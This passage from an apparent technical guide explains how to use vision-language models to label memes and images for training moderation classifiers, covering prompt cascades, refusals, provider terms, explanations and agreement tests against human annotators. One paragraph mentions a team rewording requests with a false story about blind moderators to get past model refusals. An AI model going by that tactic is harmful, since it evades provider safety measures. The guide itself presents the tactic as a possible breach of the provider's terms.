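When they asked Claude to choose among the four labels directly, its kappa against human labels was only 0.46. They then replaced the choice with a cascade, a series of yes/no questions where each answer determines the next. After a check for corrupted or unrelated pictures, the first question was whether the image contained a tiger anywhere. If not, the label was "withheld". If so, the next question was whether the tiger made the scene absurd or impossible, and a yes gave the label "disruptive". After a no, the last question was whether the tiger formed a deliberate visual metaphor in a stylised picture. The label was "integrated" if it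 did and "silent" otherwise.

The researchers used half of their human-labelled images to improve the wording of the questions. Claude labelled these images, received the ones it had got wrong, traced each error to a question and proposed a new wording. This resembles OpenAI's procedure for refining a moderation policy, except that the model does the rewording. Over several rounds, kappa on these development images rose from 0.61 to 0.68.

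The researchers then tested the final questions once on the other half.

| Decision | Claude and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| One of four labels | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Over-realized or correct | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Whether the thing appears at all | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The fall from 0.68 to 0.58 suggests that some of the new wording suited the development images in particular. Most test images came from prompts that had also produced development images. On the 148 that did not, kappa was 0.54. The researchers do not report how the original questions performed on the test images, so it is unclear how much of the gain from rewording carried over to them.

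The comparison with people also favours Claude slightly. The researchers tested Claude only on images on which the human labellers had agreed, while the figures for two people include the images on which they disagreed, about a fifth of the total.

The breakdown by type of prompt helps the team decide what to fix. For prompts about what a character imagines or remembers, Claude's kappa was 0.42, but the kappa between two people was only 0.47, so the categories probably need clearer definitions. For prompts about things hidden from view, Claude's kappa was 0.41 and the kappa between people was 0.75. People could apply those categories well enough, so the team would need better questions or a better teacher.

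A similar cascade for memes might check whether the meme refers to a listed group, then whether it demeans that group, then whether it quotes the insult to criticise it. But an early mistake would end the cascade. For example, a teacher that didn't recognise a slang term for a group would answer no to the first question and never reach the others.

### Answer format, doubt and repeated runs

A program has to read the teacher's replies, so the instructions should specify their format. Many hosted models can now guarantee that replies follow a set format, which GPT-4V could not, but a model that must return "harmful" or "harmless" will return one of them even when the image is unreadable.

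Without an "unsure" option, such images usually end up in the same category. In Modeling Collaborator, for instance, an image is negative unless PaLM 2 finds every required feature, so an unclear answer about one feature can make the label negative. The instructions should specify when to use "unsure", or a teacher may overuse it. People should label at least some of the images marked "unsure", because discarding them all would leave the student with only the easy cases.

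Asking the same question several times shows which labels are unstable. If a teacher makes independent random errors on 10% of images in each run, a majority vote of three runs would be wrong on only 2.8%. But repetition does not correct systematic errors. A teacher that cannot interpret Singapore slang may mislabel the same meme all three times, and the agreement between runs would make the wrong label look reliable. Combining different teachers can help more, if they make different mistakes.

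The order of the options can also affect the labels, because language models are sometimes more likely to choose an answer based on its place in a list. If "harmful" always comes first, that bias becomes a systematic error. Shuffling the options for each image spreads the effect across the categories. PaLI-X's answers about the tuna show how much phrasing can matter, so for yes/no questions a team can reword the question on a few hundred images and count how many labels change. When the memes are not in English, the team can also test whether the language of the instructions changes the labels.

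### Images the teacher refuses to label

Hosted models sometimes refuse to label an image, or a filter blocks the request before the model replies. This is more likely with violent, sexual or hateful images, which are often the ones the student most needs to learn. Losing a few per cent of the training images this way is therefore worse than losing the same share at random, which would hardly matter.

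Suppose a team has 10,000 memes, of which 1,000 are harmful. The teacher refuses to label 200 of the harmful ones and 90 of the others. The team loses only 2.9% of its images but 20% of the harmful ones, and the share of harmful memes falls from 10% to 8.2%. The 200 missing harmful memes are probably the most extreme. A student trained without such images may classify them badly, and a test set labelled by the same teacher won't reveal the problem, because it will lack those images too.

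The program that reads the replies can make this worse. If it looks for "Yes" and treats every other reply as "No", it will record all 200 refused harmful memes as harmless. Counting each refusal as "harmful" would be better in this example, but 90 of those 290 labels would still be wrong. If those 90 images share a feature, such as being news photographs of violence, the student would learn to flag that kind of image.

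It is safer to record refusals as a separate outcome, count them by source and language, and have people label the refused images. In the Singapore project, most of the blocked images the team noted came from a single collection. A downloadable teacher may label images that a hosted one refuses, but its labels would need a separate check.

Rewording the request to avoid refusals could break the provider's terms. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI forbids business customers from bypassing its safety measures, and a false story like the Singapore team's about blind moderators might count as bypassing them.

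### Prices, terms of use and model versions

The most direct way to choose a teacher is to compare several candidates on the same human-labelled images, using the same definition. For an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 images and 2 with 400. The chosen model's final score should come from images that were not used to select it.

Price is now a smaller obstacle than it was with GPT-4V, even for a cascade. At Ghiasvand and colleagues' estimated rates, asking GPT-5.6 Sol four questions about each of 100,000 images would cost roughly $250 to $570. The cost would probably be lower with short instructions, because their estimates are for pairs of images. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's price changes take effect 14 days after it posts them, so the price could change during a long project.

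Even a cheap labelling model is of little use if its provider forbids training the classifier on its output. OpenAI assigns ownership of the output to the customer, but bars customers from using it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. It exempts models intended mainly to "categorize, classify, or organize data", provided that the customer does not distribute them or make them commercially available to others. This exemption appears in the business terms of November 2023 (OpenAI, 2023) and in the version that the US government approved on April 30, 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, the public agreement online in October 2026 was dated January 1, 2026, so a team should check the wording of that agreement.

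A company that trains a classifier to moderate its own website fits the exception well, but one that sells the classifier or publishes it for download does not. The Singapore team put a student model on Hugging Face, so under these terms they would have to argue that it did not compete with OpenAI's products.

Anthropic has a similar restriction, but its clause states no exception for classifiers. Its commercial terms, which ConductAtlas quotes and dates to June 17, 2025, bar customers from using the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves. Anthropic's terms for schools use the same wording. The ban is broader for consumer accounts, where Anthropic lists training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models" as an example of competing. Google also forbids developers to use its Gemini API to build competing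 models. People could disagree about whether a small meme classifier competes with a general-purpose model, so a team that plans to sell one should ask the provider first.

A provider may also limit the questions a team can ask. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, forbid using image input to help identify a person or to infer private or sensitive information about one. This could affect meme labelling. Asking whether the man in a photograph is Muslim could break this rule, but a team can often get the label it needs by asking about the caption instead, such as whether it insults Muslims.

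Hosted models also change and disappear. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI may update its services, and must notify customers if an update materially reduces their functionality. Customers then have five business days to end the contract. A team that expects to add labels later should therefore keep the images, the exact instructions, the raw replies and the full name of the model version. A team that instead downloads a model and keeps a copy can run the same version again.

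Switching to a newer model can change the labels, even if the newer model is better. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* compares GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 ratings of how well 7,050 generated images matched their prompts, using identical instructions for both models. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.78, but GPT-5.2's average was 7.22 and Claude's was 5.98. If a team switched from one to the other halfway through labelling and kept a pass mark of 7, many similar images would get different labels before and after the switch.

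## Asking for explanations as well as labels

A team can also ask the teacher to explain each label in writing, and store the explanation with the label. A moderator can read the explanation when a user disputes a decision. A reviewer can use it to find mistakes, such as when Modeling Collaborator rejected an image of stuffed tomatoes because it wasn't a photo of the fish. The student can also train on explanations, which can carry more information about an image than a yes-or-no label, which carries at most one bit. For example, an explanation can identify the person in the picture, the group the joke is about and the second meaning of the caption.

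### Three ways to get an explanation

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The order of the explanation and the label therefore matters, and so does who chose the label. Three procedures are common:

- Reason first: the teacher writes its reasons and then the label, so the reasons can affect the label.
- Label first: the teacher gives the label and then explains it, so the explanation comes too late to affect the label.
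- Justification: the team gives the teacher a label that a person chose and asks why it is right.

Suppose a meme shows a young man asleep beside five empty plates, with the caption "Grandma said I look thin". An annotator mistakenly marks it harmful and lists the elderly as the target. A teacher that has to justify this label might write, "The meme mocks older women as controlling and obsessed with food, which reinforces a stereotype about age." Given the label "harmless", it might write, "This is an affectionate joke about a generous grandmother, and it teases only the young man." Both explanations are fluent and fit the picture, so a reader of the first would have no hint that the label was wrong. If the teacher had reasoned about the meme without seeing the human label, it would probably have answered "harmless", and the disagreement would have exposed the mistake.

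The Singapore team asked GPT-4V to justify the human label wherever one existed. GPT-4V judged the other images itself, so the training data mixes explanations of its own judgements with justifications of human labels.

An explanation can fit the opposite label after only small changes. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) includes two explanations of one Arabic meme, which a model wrote before and after an extra round of training. In the meme, a man in an American-flag hat tells his father that he is coming, and the father, in traditional dress, wishes him a safe journey. Both explanations describe the scene in almost the same words, but the earlier one follows the label "not propaganda" and describes the tone as lighthearted, while the later one follows the label "propaganda" and describes an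 appeal to emotions and cultural values.

### Explanations written for a known label

Asking a model to justify a label it has been given is tempting because it produces tidier text. For *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) needed reasons for a training set of images that people had already labelled as safe or unsafe. When a model had only the image and the safety policy, its reasons were often incoherent or ignored the policy. The researchers therefore filled in the human rating and category on a form and had Llava-34B, a downloadable vision-language model, write only the reason. For a picture of a soldier with a rifle, rated safe, the model suggested that the setting was "possibly a checkpoint or a patrol area", a guess that supports the rating it had been given.

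Helff and colleagues trained two students on this material, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Training raised the larger student's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe ones) from 60.8% to 90.8%. They do not report a student trained on the labels alone, so it is unclear whether the explanations contributed to the gain.

Three of the researchers' colleagues checked LlavaGuard's output on 105 images each. They agreed with 88% of the safety ratings, 87% of the categories and 81% of the explanations. So they accepted the rating but not the explanation for at least 7% of the images.

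These figures are probably too high. The colleagues saw LlavaGuard's answer before giving their own, and accepting it took one menu choice, while rejecting it opened three more menus. Many of the images also came from general collections such as ImageNet, where LlavaGuard rates 98.5% of pictures safe, and it is easy to agree that an ordinary photograph is safe. Helff and colleagues do not report how many of the sampled images were unsafe.

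People can also write the explanations. *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (Hee, Chong and Lee, 2023) introduced HatReD, a set of 3,304 reasons for 3,228 hateful memes from Meta's dataset. One meme pairs a picture of Anne Frank with a caption about an oven and a smell of gas. Someone who doesn't recognise her cannot explain the meme, so the researchers showed annotators the names that a Google image tool found and encouraged them to look up unfamiliar ones. Four native English speakers wrote the reasons after practising on four batches of 20 memes each. They rated one another's reasons for 1,200 memes, giving averages of 4.97 out of 5 for fluency and 4.81 for relevance.

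These annotators were justifying a known label too, since they were told the type of group attacked and the type of attack. HatReD also covers only hateful memes, so a student trained on it would see no explanations of why a meme that mentions Jews or disabled people can be harmless.

Hee and colleagues used the reasons to train several small language models. One of them scored 4.67 for fluency but 2.68 for relevance, so it had learned to write like the annotators much better than it had learned to interpret memes.

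### Whether explanations improve detection

Three studies compare training with and without explanations on Meta's Hateful Memes dataset: *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study by Kmainasi and colleagues, and *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes, out of 100. Kmainasi and colleagues used a different test set from the other two, so scores are best compared within a row.

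| Study | Who wrote the explanations | Labels only | Simplest version with explanations | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | The student | 75.0 | 74.5 | 81.1 |
| Kmainasi and colleagues | GPT-4o, plus reasoning by GPT-4.1 | 77 | 75 | 80 |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75.2 | 70.9 | 83.4 |

In all three, simply adding explanations gave a lower score than labels alone, and a more elaborate method gave a higher one. One likely reason for the drop is the way ordinary training counts errors. It minimises a sum over every token of the desired reply:

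L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x)

Here x is the meme with its instructions, and y_t is the token at position t. If a reply has 100 tokens of explanation and one token for the label, only one of the 101 terms concerns the label. The student can greatly reduce the total by imitating the style of the explanations, even if its labels don't improve.

Mei and colleagues had their student, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, write its own explanations. After training on labels alone, it scored 75.0 when it answered directly and 74.5 when it had to explain first. A 3-billion-parameter version fell much further, from 71.9 to 62.3, so making a very small student reason before it answers may lower its score substantially.

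The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, in which the student writes several replies to each meme and training makes the better ones more likely. The method compares each reply's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose the student gets the label right in three of four attempts, earning 1 for each of those and 0 for the other. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. But a right answer with a false explanation also gets +0.58. With rewards only for the right label and format, the score stayed at 74.5.

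Three changes raised it. Training the student first on a policy manual, which defines each kind of target and attack, brought it to 75.8. Having it practise naming targets and attacks before it judged whether memes were hateful brought it to 78.4. The last change, to 81.1, was a reward based on how firmly the explanation led to an answer. The researchers measured this by the entropy of the answer d, given the explanation e and the meme x:

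H = −Σ_d p(d | e, x) log p(d | e, x)

If the student gives "Yes" a probability of 99%, H is about 0.06, and at 60% it is about 0.67. A correct answer received more reward when H was low, and a confident wrong answer lost some reward.

The full method also used definitions and more detailed labels, so explanations account for only part of the rise from 75.0 to 81.1. RA-HMD, an earlier system that answers directly, scored 80.2 with the help of similar memes it looked up.

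Mei and colleagues also varied the first stage of training while keeping the later stages the same. The final score was 79.2 when the first stage used HatReD's human-written reasons, 78.9 when it used only the names of the targets and attack types, and 81.1 when the instructions also included their definitions. Starting with yes-or-no labels led to a score of 73.5. In this experiment, a few well-defined categories were at least as useful as sentences written by people, and they are much easier to check.

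Kmainasi and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on explanations written by GPT-4o and checked by people, and on longer reasoning by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 received the correct labels, so its reasoning justified answers it already had, although it was instructed to reason independently. Training on labels and explanations gave a macro-F1 of 75. Adding targets and attack types raised this to 77, adding GPT-4.1's reasoning raised it to 78, and reinforcement learning raised it to 80. Training on labels alone gave 77, but with a different version of Qwen3-VL-8B, so the comparison is not exact.

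The gain did not carry over clearly to Arabic. On a set of Arabic memes with four labels, including "propaganda", the label-only model had an accuracy of 76.6% and a macro-F1 of 59.4. The model trained with explanations and reinforcement learning had an accuracy of 72.6% and a macro-F1 of 59.7. Its average F1 score across the four categories was slightly higher, but it labelled about 45 fewer of the 1,134 test memes correctly.

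The same study also prompted nine models, without training them, to give both a label and an explanation. Asking them to reason step by step before answering raised their average macro-F1 by 2.2 points on the English memes and 7.9 on the Arabic ones. GPT-4.1's English score rose from 70.0 to 71.9, but its Arabic score fell from 35.0 to 29.0. A team can find out which order suits its own teacher by trying both on the same human-labelled images.

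Xu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that explanations can help, because they report results with and without the explanation stage. They gave GPT-4o each meme with its human label and target, and had it write one or two Wikipedia queries. GPT-4o then used the search results to explain what the text and picture each convey and how they work together.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three separate stages:

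1. It learned to write the explanations.
2. It learned to answer only "Yes" or "No".
3. It trained further on the memes about which it was least confident.

Adding the first stage, the explanation stage, raised the score from 80.3 to 83.4. Without the third stage, it raised the score more, from 75.2 to 81.8. That is 63 more correct labels on 1,000 test memes. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra training or from the targets, which the student also learned to write in the first stage.

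People had labelled all the memes in these comparisons. When the teacher supplies the training labels instead, it could justify a wrong label with a detailed and well-researched explanation, and none of the three studies tests what a student learns from such examples.

### What human ratings can settle

An explanation can describe the image accurately, support the label, or state what produced the label, and doing one of these doesn't guarantee the others. In the invented grandmother meme, the explanation "The meme mocks older women" supports the label "harmful", but it misdescribes the joke, and the label came from the annotator's slip.

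Each study asked its raters something slightly different.

| Study | What raters judged | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hee and colleagues | Whether a human-written reason reflects the implied hate | 4.81 out of 5 | Truth |
| Kmainasi and colleagues | Whether GPT-4.1's reasoning rests on visible content | 4.63 out of 5 in English, 4.28 in Arabic | Truth |
| Xu and colleagues | Whether the student's explanation is logical and fits the meme | 2.14 out of 5 before training, 3.67 after | Mostly truth |
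| Mei and colleagues | Whether the student's answer follows from its explanation | 96% with basic reinforcement learning, 100% with the full method | Support |
| Helff and colleagues | Whether LlavaGuard's explanation is correct | 81% | Truth and support together |

Support is the easiest property to judge because a rater needs only the explanation and the label, but it is weak evidence that the label is right. Mei and colleagues' full method mislabelled nearly one meme in five, yet raters found that every answer they checked followed from its explanation. Unless those answers all happened to be correct, the student also wrote coherent reasons for wrong answers.

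Judging whether an explanation is true requires the image and often some background knowledge. A rater who has never heard of the malls NEX or JCUBE cannot tell whether an explanation of the joke about them is right. Even with trained annotators and clear templates, Hee and colleagues' raters gave identical relevance scores for only 81% of the reasons, compared with 94% for fluency. Raters would do better to judge the explanation before they see the label, so the label doesn't influence how they read the picture.

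Human ratings cannot show whether an explanation produced the label. Kmainasi and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not measure the model's internal reasoning. An explanation did not produce the label if the teacher wrote it after choosing the label or was given the label to explain. An explanation written first may have produced the label, but the teacher might have chosen the same label without it. To find out, a team would have to alter the explanation and have the teacher choose the label again. If the teacher still answers "harmful" after the team deletes the sentence about mocking older women, the label did not depend on that sentence.

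Kmainasi and colleagues' training records give slight evidence that labels can depend little on the written reasoning. During reinforcement learning on the Arabic memes, the replies became shorter while the rewards kept rising. Adding a reward for a minimum length of reasoning stopped the replies from shrinking but did not improve accuracy, which was 72.9% without the reward and 72.6% with it. Macro-F1 rose from 57.7 to 59.7, which suggests that the extra reasoning may have helped with the rarer categories.

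Some researchers use a language model to judge explanations because human ratings are slow to collect. GPT-4o mini gave Mei and colleagues' explanations an average of 6.2 out of 10 when it compared them with HatReD's. GPT-5 gave the same explanations 5.0, and Gemma 3 gave them 7.0. All the judges ranked the full method first, so such scores are useful for comparing methods, but a single score means little. One version of the judge's instructions capped an explanation's score at 2 if the student had labelled the meme harmless, so that score partly measured the label.

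### When explanations are worth the cost

Explanations are most clearly useful for finding errors. Kmainasi and colleagues give the example of an Arabic meme that jokes about the different costs of private and government schools. Their model misread the word for "private" as the name Al Ahly. The resulting explanation contained praise for "Al Ahly's dedication to education" and an accusation that the government neglects schools, and the model labelled the meme propaganda. With only the label, an Arabic speaker could tell that they disagreed with the model but not why. With the explanation, they can see which word caused the mistake and search the other explanations for the same misreading.

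But if nobody catches the mistake, a student trained on the explanation learns the mistranslation as well as the wrong label. The same could happen with any name, place or motive that the teacher invents. Looking up facts may reduce the problem. In a comparison of 100 hateful memes, human raters usually preferred explanations from Xu and colleagues' Wikipedia procedure to explanations GPT-4o wrote directly, which they chose less than 10% of the time.

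Training on reasons might also help a student apply what it has learned to new rules or new kinds of input. Helff and colleagues tested LlavaGuard on images that the usual policy would ban but a modified policy allowed. Judging by their combined scores, the larger student got about 89% of these right. It also caught 91% of unsafe images. However, its training included examples with modified policies, so the labels in those examples, rather than the reasons, could explain the result.

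Explanations can also let a text-only model classify images, as in the leading entry in AI Singapore's contest. In *On VLMs for Diverse Tasks in Multimodal Meme Classification*, Gavit, Mazumder and colleagues (2025) trained small text models on descriptions and interpretations of memes written by vision-language models. The best of these models beat an earlier specialised system on sentiment (48.3 against 38.3) but did worse on misogyny (79.5 against 87.4). They did not report results for a matched version without the explanations. Their approach also needs a vision-language model to interpret every new image, which removes much of the saving from using a small student.

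A short structured explanation may be enough for moderators. Mei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Calabrese and colleagues, which found that structured explanations made moderators faster. The prose explanations that student models write are less impressive so far. Raters gave those from Mei and colleagues' model an average of 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness, up from 1.6 with basic reinforcement learning.

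An explanation can also be more convincing than it is sound. Before training, Xu and colleagues' student scored 4.47 out of 5 for readability and 2.14 for soundness. After training, it scored 4.06 for persuasiveness and 3.67 for soundness. The raters saw only hateful memes, so these scores don't show how persuasive the student would be when it wrongly labels a harmless meme hateful, which is the case that matters most to a user whose post a moderator is about to remove. A moderator could decide first and read the explanation afterwards, though that would save less time.

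Long explanations are more of a problem for a student that handles millions of images than for the teacher, which explains each training image once. A label can be a single token, but the replies of Mei and colleagues' student averaged 52 tokens after it was trained to name targets and attacks. Kmainasi and colleagues aimed for explanations of about 100 words, with further reasoning before them. Xu and colleagues avoid most of this extra text by training their student on explanations but having it answer only "Yes" or "No". It can still explain the few images that a moderator needs to review. Because those explanations come after the answer, the moderator should treat them as arguments to check against the image, not as a record of how the student produced its answer.

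## Checking the labels against human annotators

A model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong label, so a team still needs people to label some of the same images. The check has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the images the teacher has labelled.
2. Add extra images from rare categories and from known weak spots, such as memes in a language the teacher reads poorly.
3. Have at least three people label each image from the same definition the teacher used, without seeing its answer or one another's.
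4. Compare the labels separately for each category, source and language, as well as overall.

### How many images to check

The Singapore team looked at 0.1% of the images that had no earlier human labels. Even 0.1% of the whole collection would have been only 112 images. Suppose people agreed with GPT-4V on 90% of those. The 95% interval, or roughly the range of true rates that could easily have produced this result, would be

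90% ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 112) = 90% ± 5.6 percentage points

Across 112,277 memes, the number of disputed labels could be anywhere from about 5,000 to about 17,500. At 90% agreement, a team needs to check about 380 images for a confidence interval of ±3 percentage points, and about 860 for ±2 points.

Rare categories are a bigger problem. A category that makes up 5% of the collection would contribute about six of the 112 images. If people agreed with the teacher on five of the six, the true agreement rate could be from about 44% to 97%. A kind of meme that makes up 1% of the collection would be missing from about one in three samples of this size.

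A much larger random sample can have the same weakness. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) built a text classifier to moderate Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole. Three language models labelled 138,000 forum comments, and crowd workers then labelled 11,997 of them, three workers to a comment. On self-harm, the workers and the models agreed on all 6,817 comments where each group was unanimous. But the models had found self-harm in only 82 of the 138,000 comments, so those 6,817 probably included about four such comments. A model that never reported self-harm would have agreed with the workers on about 99.9% of the 6,817.

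A team can't tell in advance which images are harmful, but it can sample by the teacher's label. Suppose the teacher flags 5% of a collection, and people check 300 flagged images and 300 unflagged ones. They confirm 70% of the flags and 95% of the "harmless" labels. Unflagged images are 19 times as common as flagged ones, so the agreement for the whole collection is 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 95%, or about 94%, compared with a simple average of 82.5%.

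The teacher finds only 42% of the harmful images, a serious fault that the 94% figure doesn't show. Of every 1,000 images, it correctly flags 35 and misses about 48 harmful ones among the 950 it doesn't flag. Annotators can detect these misses only by checking unflagged images, and they need to check many. With 300 of them, the interval for the share of harmful images found still runs from about 33% to 60%.

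Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) used a balanced sample of this sort in *ShieldCLIP*. Their training set pairs generated captions with generated images, and software labelled each caption and each image safe or unsafe. For the human check, they drew 1,000 pairs evenly from the four possible combinations of labels. Pairs with a safe caption and an unsafe image make up 8.4% of the full set but about a quarter of the sample. The software matched the majority of three annotators on 86% of captions and 81% of images in this sample. To estimate agreement for the full training set, they would have to weight the results for each combination by how common it is in that set.

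Hand-picked difficult examples can quickly expose a bad teacher, but they are little help in estimating the error rate on ordinary material. Foo and Khoo compared four candidates on 200 comments, chosen because they expected models to get them wrong. Llama 2 called nearly all of the comments unsafe, and 73% of its flags were right, hardly better than the 71.5% it would have got by flagging everything, so the researchers dropped it.

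*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is important to report each category separately. The researchers used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small downloadable vision-language model, to judge whether generated pictures broke a safety policy. The model labelled each picture "safe", "partial", "full" (a clear violation) or "not relevant" (nothing to judge). Twenty people also labelled the pictures, and the researchers kept the 328 with at least three votes. The table combines "safe" and "partial" into one category.

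| Category | People's majority chose it | Qwen3-VL-8B chose it | Both chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or partial | 211 | 164 | 160 |
| Full violation | 34 | 85 | 32 |
| Not relevant | 83 | 79 | 79 |

The model and the human annotators agreed on 82.6% of labels overall. The model caught 32 of the 34 clear violations, which would suit a team that worries mainly about missed cases. But 53 of its 85 flags were wrong, and a student trained on those labels would probably over-flag too. Some of the mismatch may come from the instructions, because the model received detailed rules for each kind of harm, while the annotators received a one-paragraph summary.

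These checks can be inexpensive. Foo and Khoo paid S$0.20 per label, and their workers labelled about 160 comments an hour. At those rates, three labels on each of 600 images would cost S$360 and take about 11 hours of work, though memes may take longer than comments. Their workers saw warnings about the content, could stop at any time and had access to mental health resources.

### Why agreement between people is the yardstick

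Even a perfect teacher wouldn't always agree with people, because people make mistakes and disagree with one another. Suppose there are two categories and each annotator is right on 90% of images, with independent errors. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of images. A teacher that agrees with individual annotators 82% of the time therefore does as well on this measure as another annotator would.

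Most studies compare the teacher with the annotators' majority label instead. The majority of three such annotators is right on 97% of images, so it is a better reference than any one of them. But there is no obvious threshold for how often the teacher should agree with the majority. The annotators' own rate of agreement with it is an unfair standard for the teacher, because each annotator's vote helps decide the majority label.

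| Labeller | Agreement with the majority of three | Agreement with one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect teacher | 97% | 90% |
| A teacher as accurate as the annotators | 88% | 82% |
| One of the three annotators | 91% | 82% |

A teacher exactly as accurate as the annotators would score 3 points lower than they do against the majority label, so it would look slightly worse than a person. Comparing the teacher with each annotator in turn avoids this problem.

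Both methods assume that annotators' errors are mostly independent. If all three annotators mislabel a meme because they miss the same reference, the teacher's correct label counts as an error.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the one-at-a-time comparison into a yes-or-no test of whether the teacher represents a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does.

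1. Set aside one annotator, j.
2. For each image, work out what share of the remaining annotators chose the teacher's label, and what share chose j's label.
3. Give the teacher a point if its share is at least as high as j's, and give j a point if j's share is at least as high as the teacher's. Both get a point for a tie.
4. Call the fraction of images on which the teacher gets a point ρ_T, and the fraction on which the annotator does ρ_j. The teacher "wins" against j if a statistical test supports ρ_T > ρ_j − ε.
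5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The teacher passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin ε allows for the lower cost of machine labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained workers or students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose three trained workers label 100 memes. With the first worker set aside, the teacher and the worker tie on 80 memes, the teacher fits the other two workers better on 9, and the worker fits them better on 11. Then ρ_T is 0.89 and ρ_j is 0.91. The differences between their points have a standard deviation of 0.449, so the test statistic is

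t = (0.02 − 0.15) / (0.449 / √100) = −2.9

A result that low would be very unlikely if the teacher really trailed by 0.15, so the teacher wins this comparison even though it fits slightly worse. With a margin of 0.1, t would be −1.8, which isn't low enough to win after correcting for three tests.

The choice of margin can therefore decide the outcome. Calderon and colleagues tried different margins on ten datasets. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. A team should fix the margin before it sees the results.

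The test needs at least three annotators and 30 items. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items were usually enough with a margin of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.1. In one of their datasets, six annotators scored photographs of skin lesions. Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six and GPT-4o against none, although their scores correlated similarly with people's (0.73 and 0.67). Every model passed on questions about colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders, which is a reason to test each question separately.

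The basic version of the test can pass a poor teacher when a category is rare. If each annotator flags 5% of the images, a teacher that never flags anything differs from each annotator on only 5% of them. It can't trail an annotator by more than 0.05, which is within even the smallest recommended margin, so it would pass with 100 images. Calderon and colleagues saw a similar effect when people rated the factual consistency of summaries. People gave the top score 89% of the time, and the model that passed, Mistral, also gave mostly top scores. They offer an adjusted version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

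A newer test from an overlapping team handles this better. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, drop the requirement that the same people label every item, which crowd projects often can't meet. Their program draws a random sample of items, takes three human labels for each and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and calculates alpha again. The program repeats this hundreds of times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the draws,

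α_mixed + 0.1 × (1 − α_people) > α_people

Swapping in the model is allowed to increase disagreement by about a tenth. If people flag 5% of images and have an alpha of 0.60, the allowed loss is 0.04. A model that never flags anything would cut alpha to about 0.29, so it would clearly fail.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), and in 47% when each used the instructions that suited it best. The strongest evidence for the test comes from CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs for which the correct labels are known. Eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

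The datasets on which every model failed include one of hate speech, which is probably the closest of the 20 to offensive memes, although it contains only text. Another is Flickr8k, where experts rated captions for photographs. The experts agreed so closely (alpha was 0.87) that the test allowed a loss of only 0.013, and Gemini 3.7 Flash failed with a loss of about 0.02.

### Agreement in recent studies

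In *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026), five models wrote descriptions of visual puzzles. GPT-5.2 judged whether each description was correct by comparing it with a reference description that people had checked.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) altered the internal workings of an image generator and asked people how its pictures had changed. Three people labelled every item in five of the ten experiments, and one person labelled the items in the other five. Qwen3.6, a downloadable vision-language model, answered the same questions, following a translation of the same instructions.

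| Study | Labeller | Question | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Is this description of a puzzle correct? | 92.8% (kappa 0.86) | – |
| Poppi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Is this caption unsafe? | 86% | – |
| Poppi and colleagues | NudeNet and Q16 | Is this image unsafe? | 81% | – |
| Kil and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Which of four safety categories? | 62.2% | – |
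| Kil and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | The same, with two categories merged | 82.6% | – |
| Mazur and colleagues | Qwen3.6 | Has the cat gone? | 93% | 90% |
| Mazur and colleagues | Qwen3.6 | Has a cat appeared or gone? | 87% | 85% |
| Mazur and colleagues | Qwen3.6 | Does the picture show the baseball sense of a word? | 83% | 87% |
| Mazur and colleagues | Qwen3.6 | How has the layout changed? | 72% | 74% |
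| Mazur and colleagues | Qwen3.6 | Is the baseball bat still recognisable? | 49% | 79% |
| Mazur and colleagues | Qwen3.6 | Has the reflection gone? | 63% | one annotator |

Mazur and colleagues' results are the easiest to interpret because most of them come with a matching figure for people. On layout, the model did almost as well as another annotator, with 72% agreement compared with 74% between two people. It failed on the baseball bat, with 49% compared with 79% for people. Pooling the five experiments with three annotators would give about 70% for the model and 77% for people, and would hide that most of the gap comes from one question.

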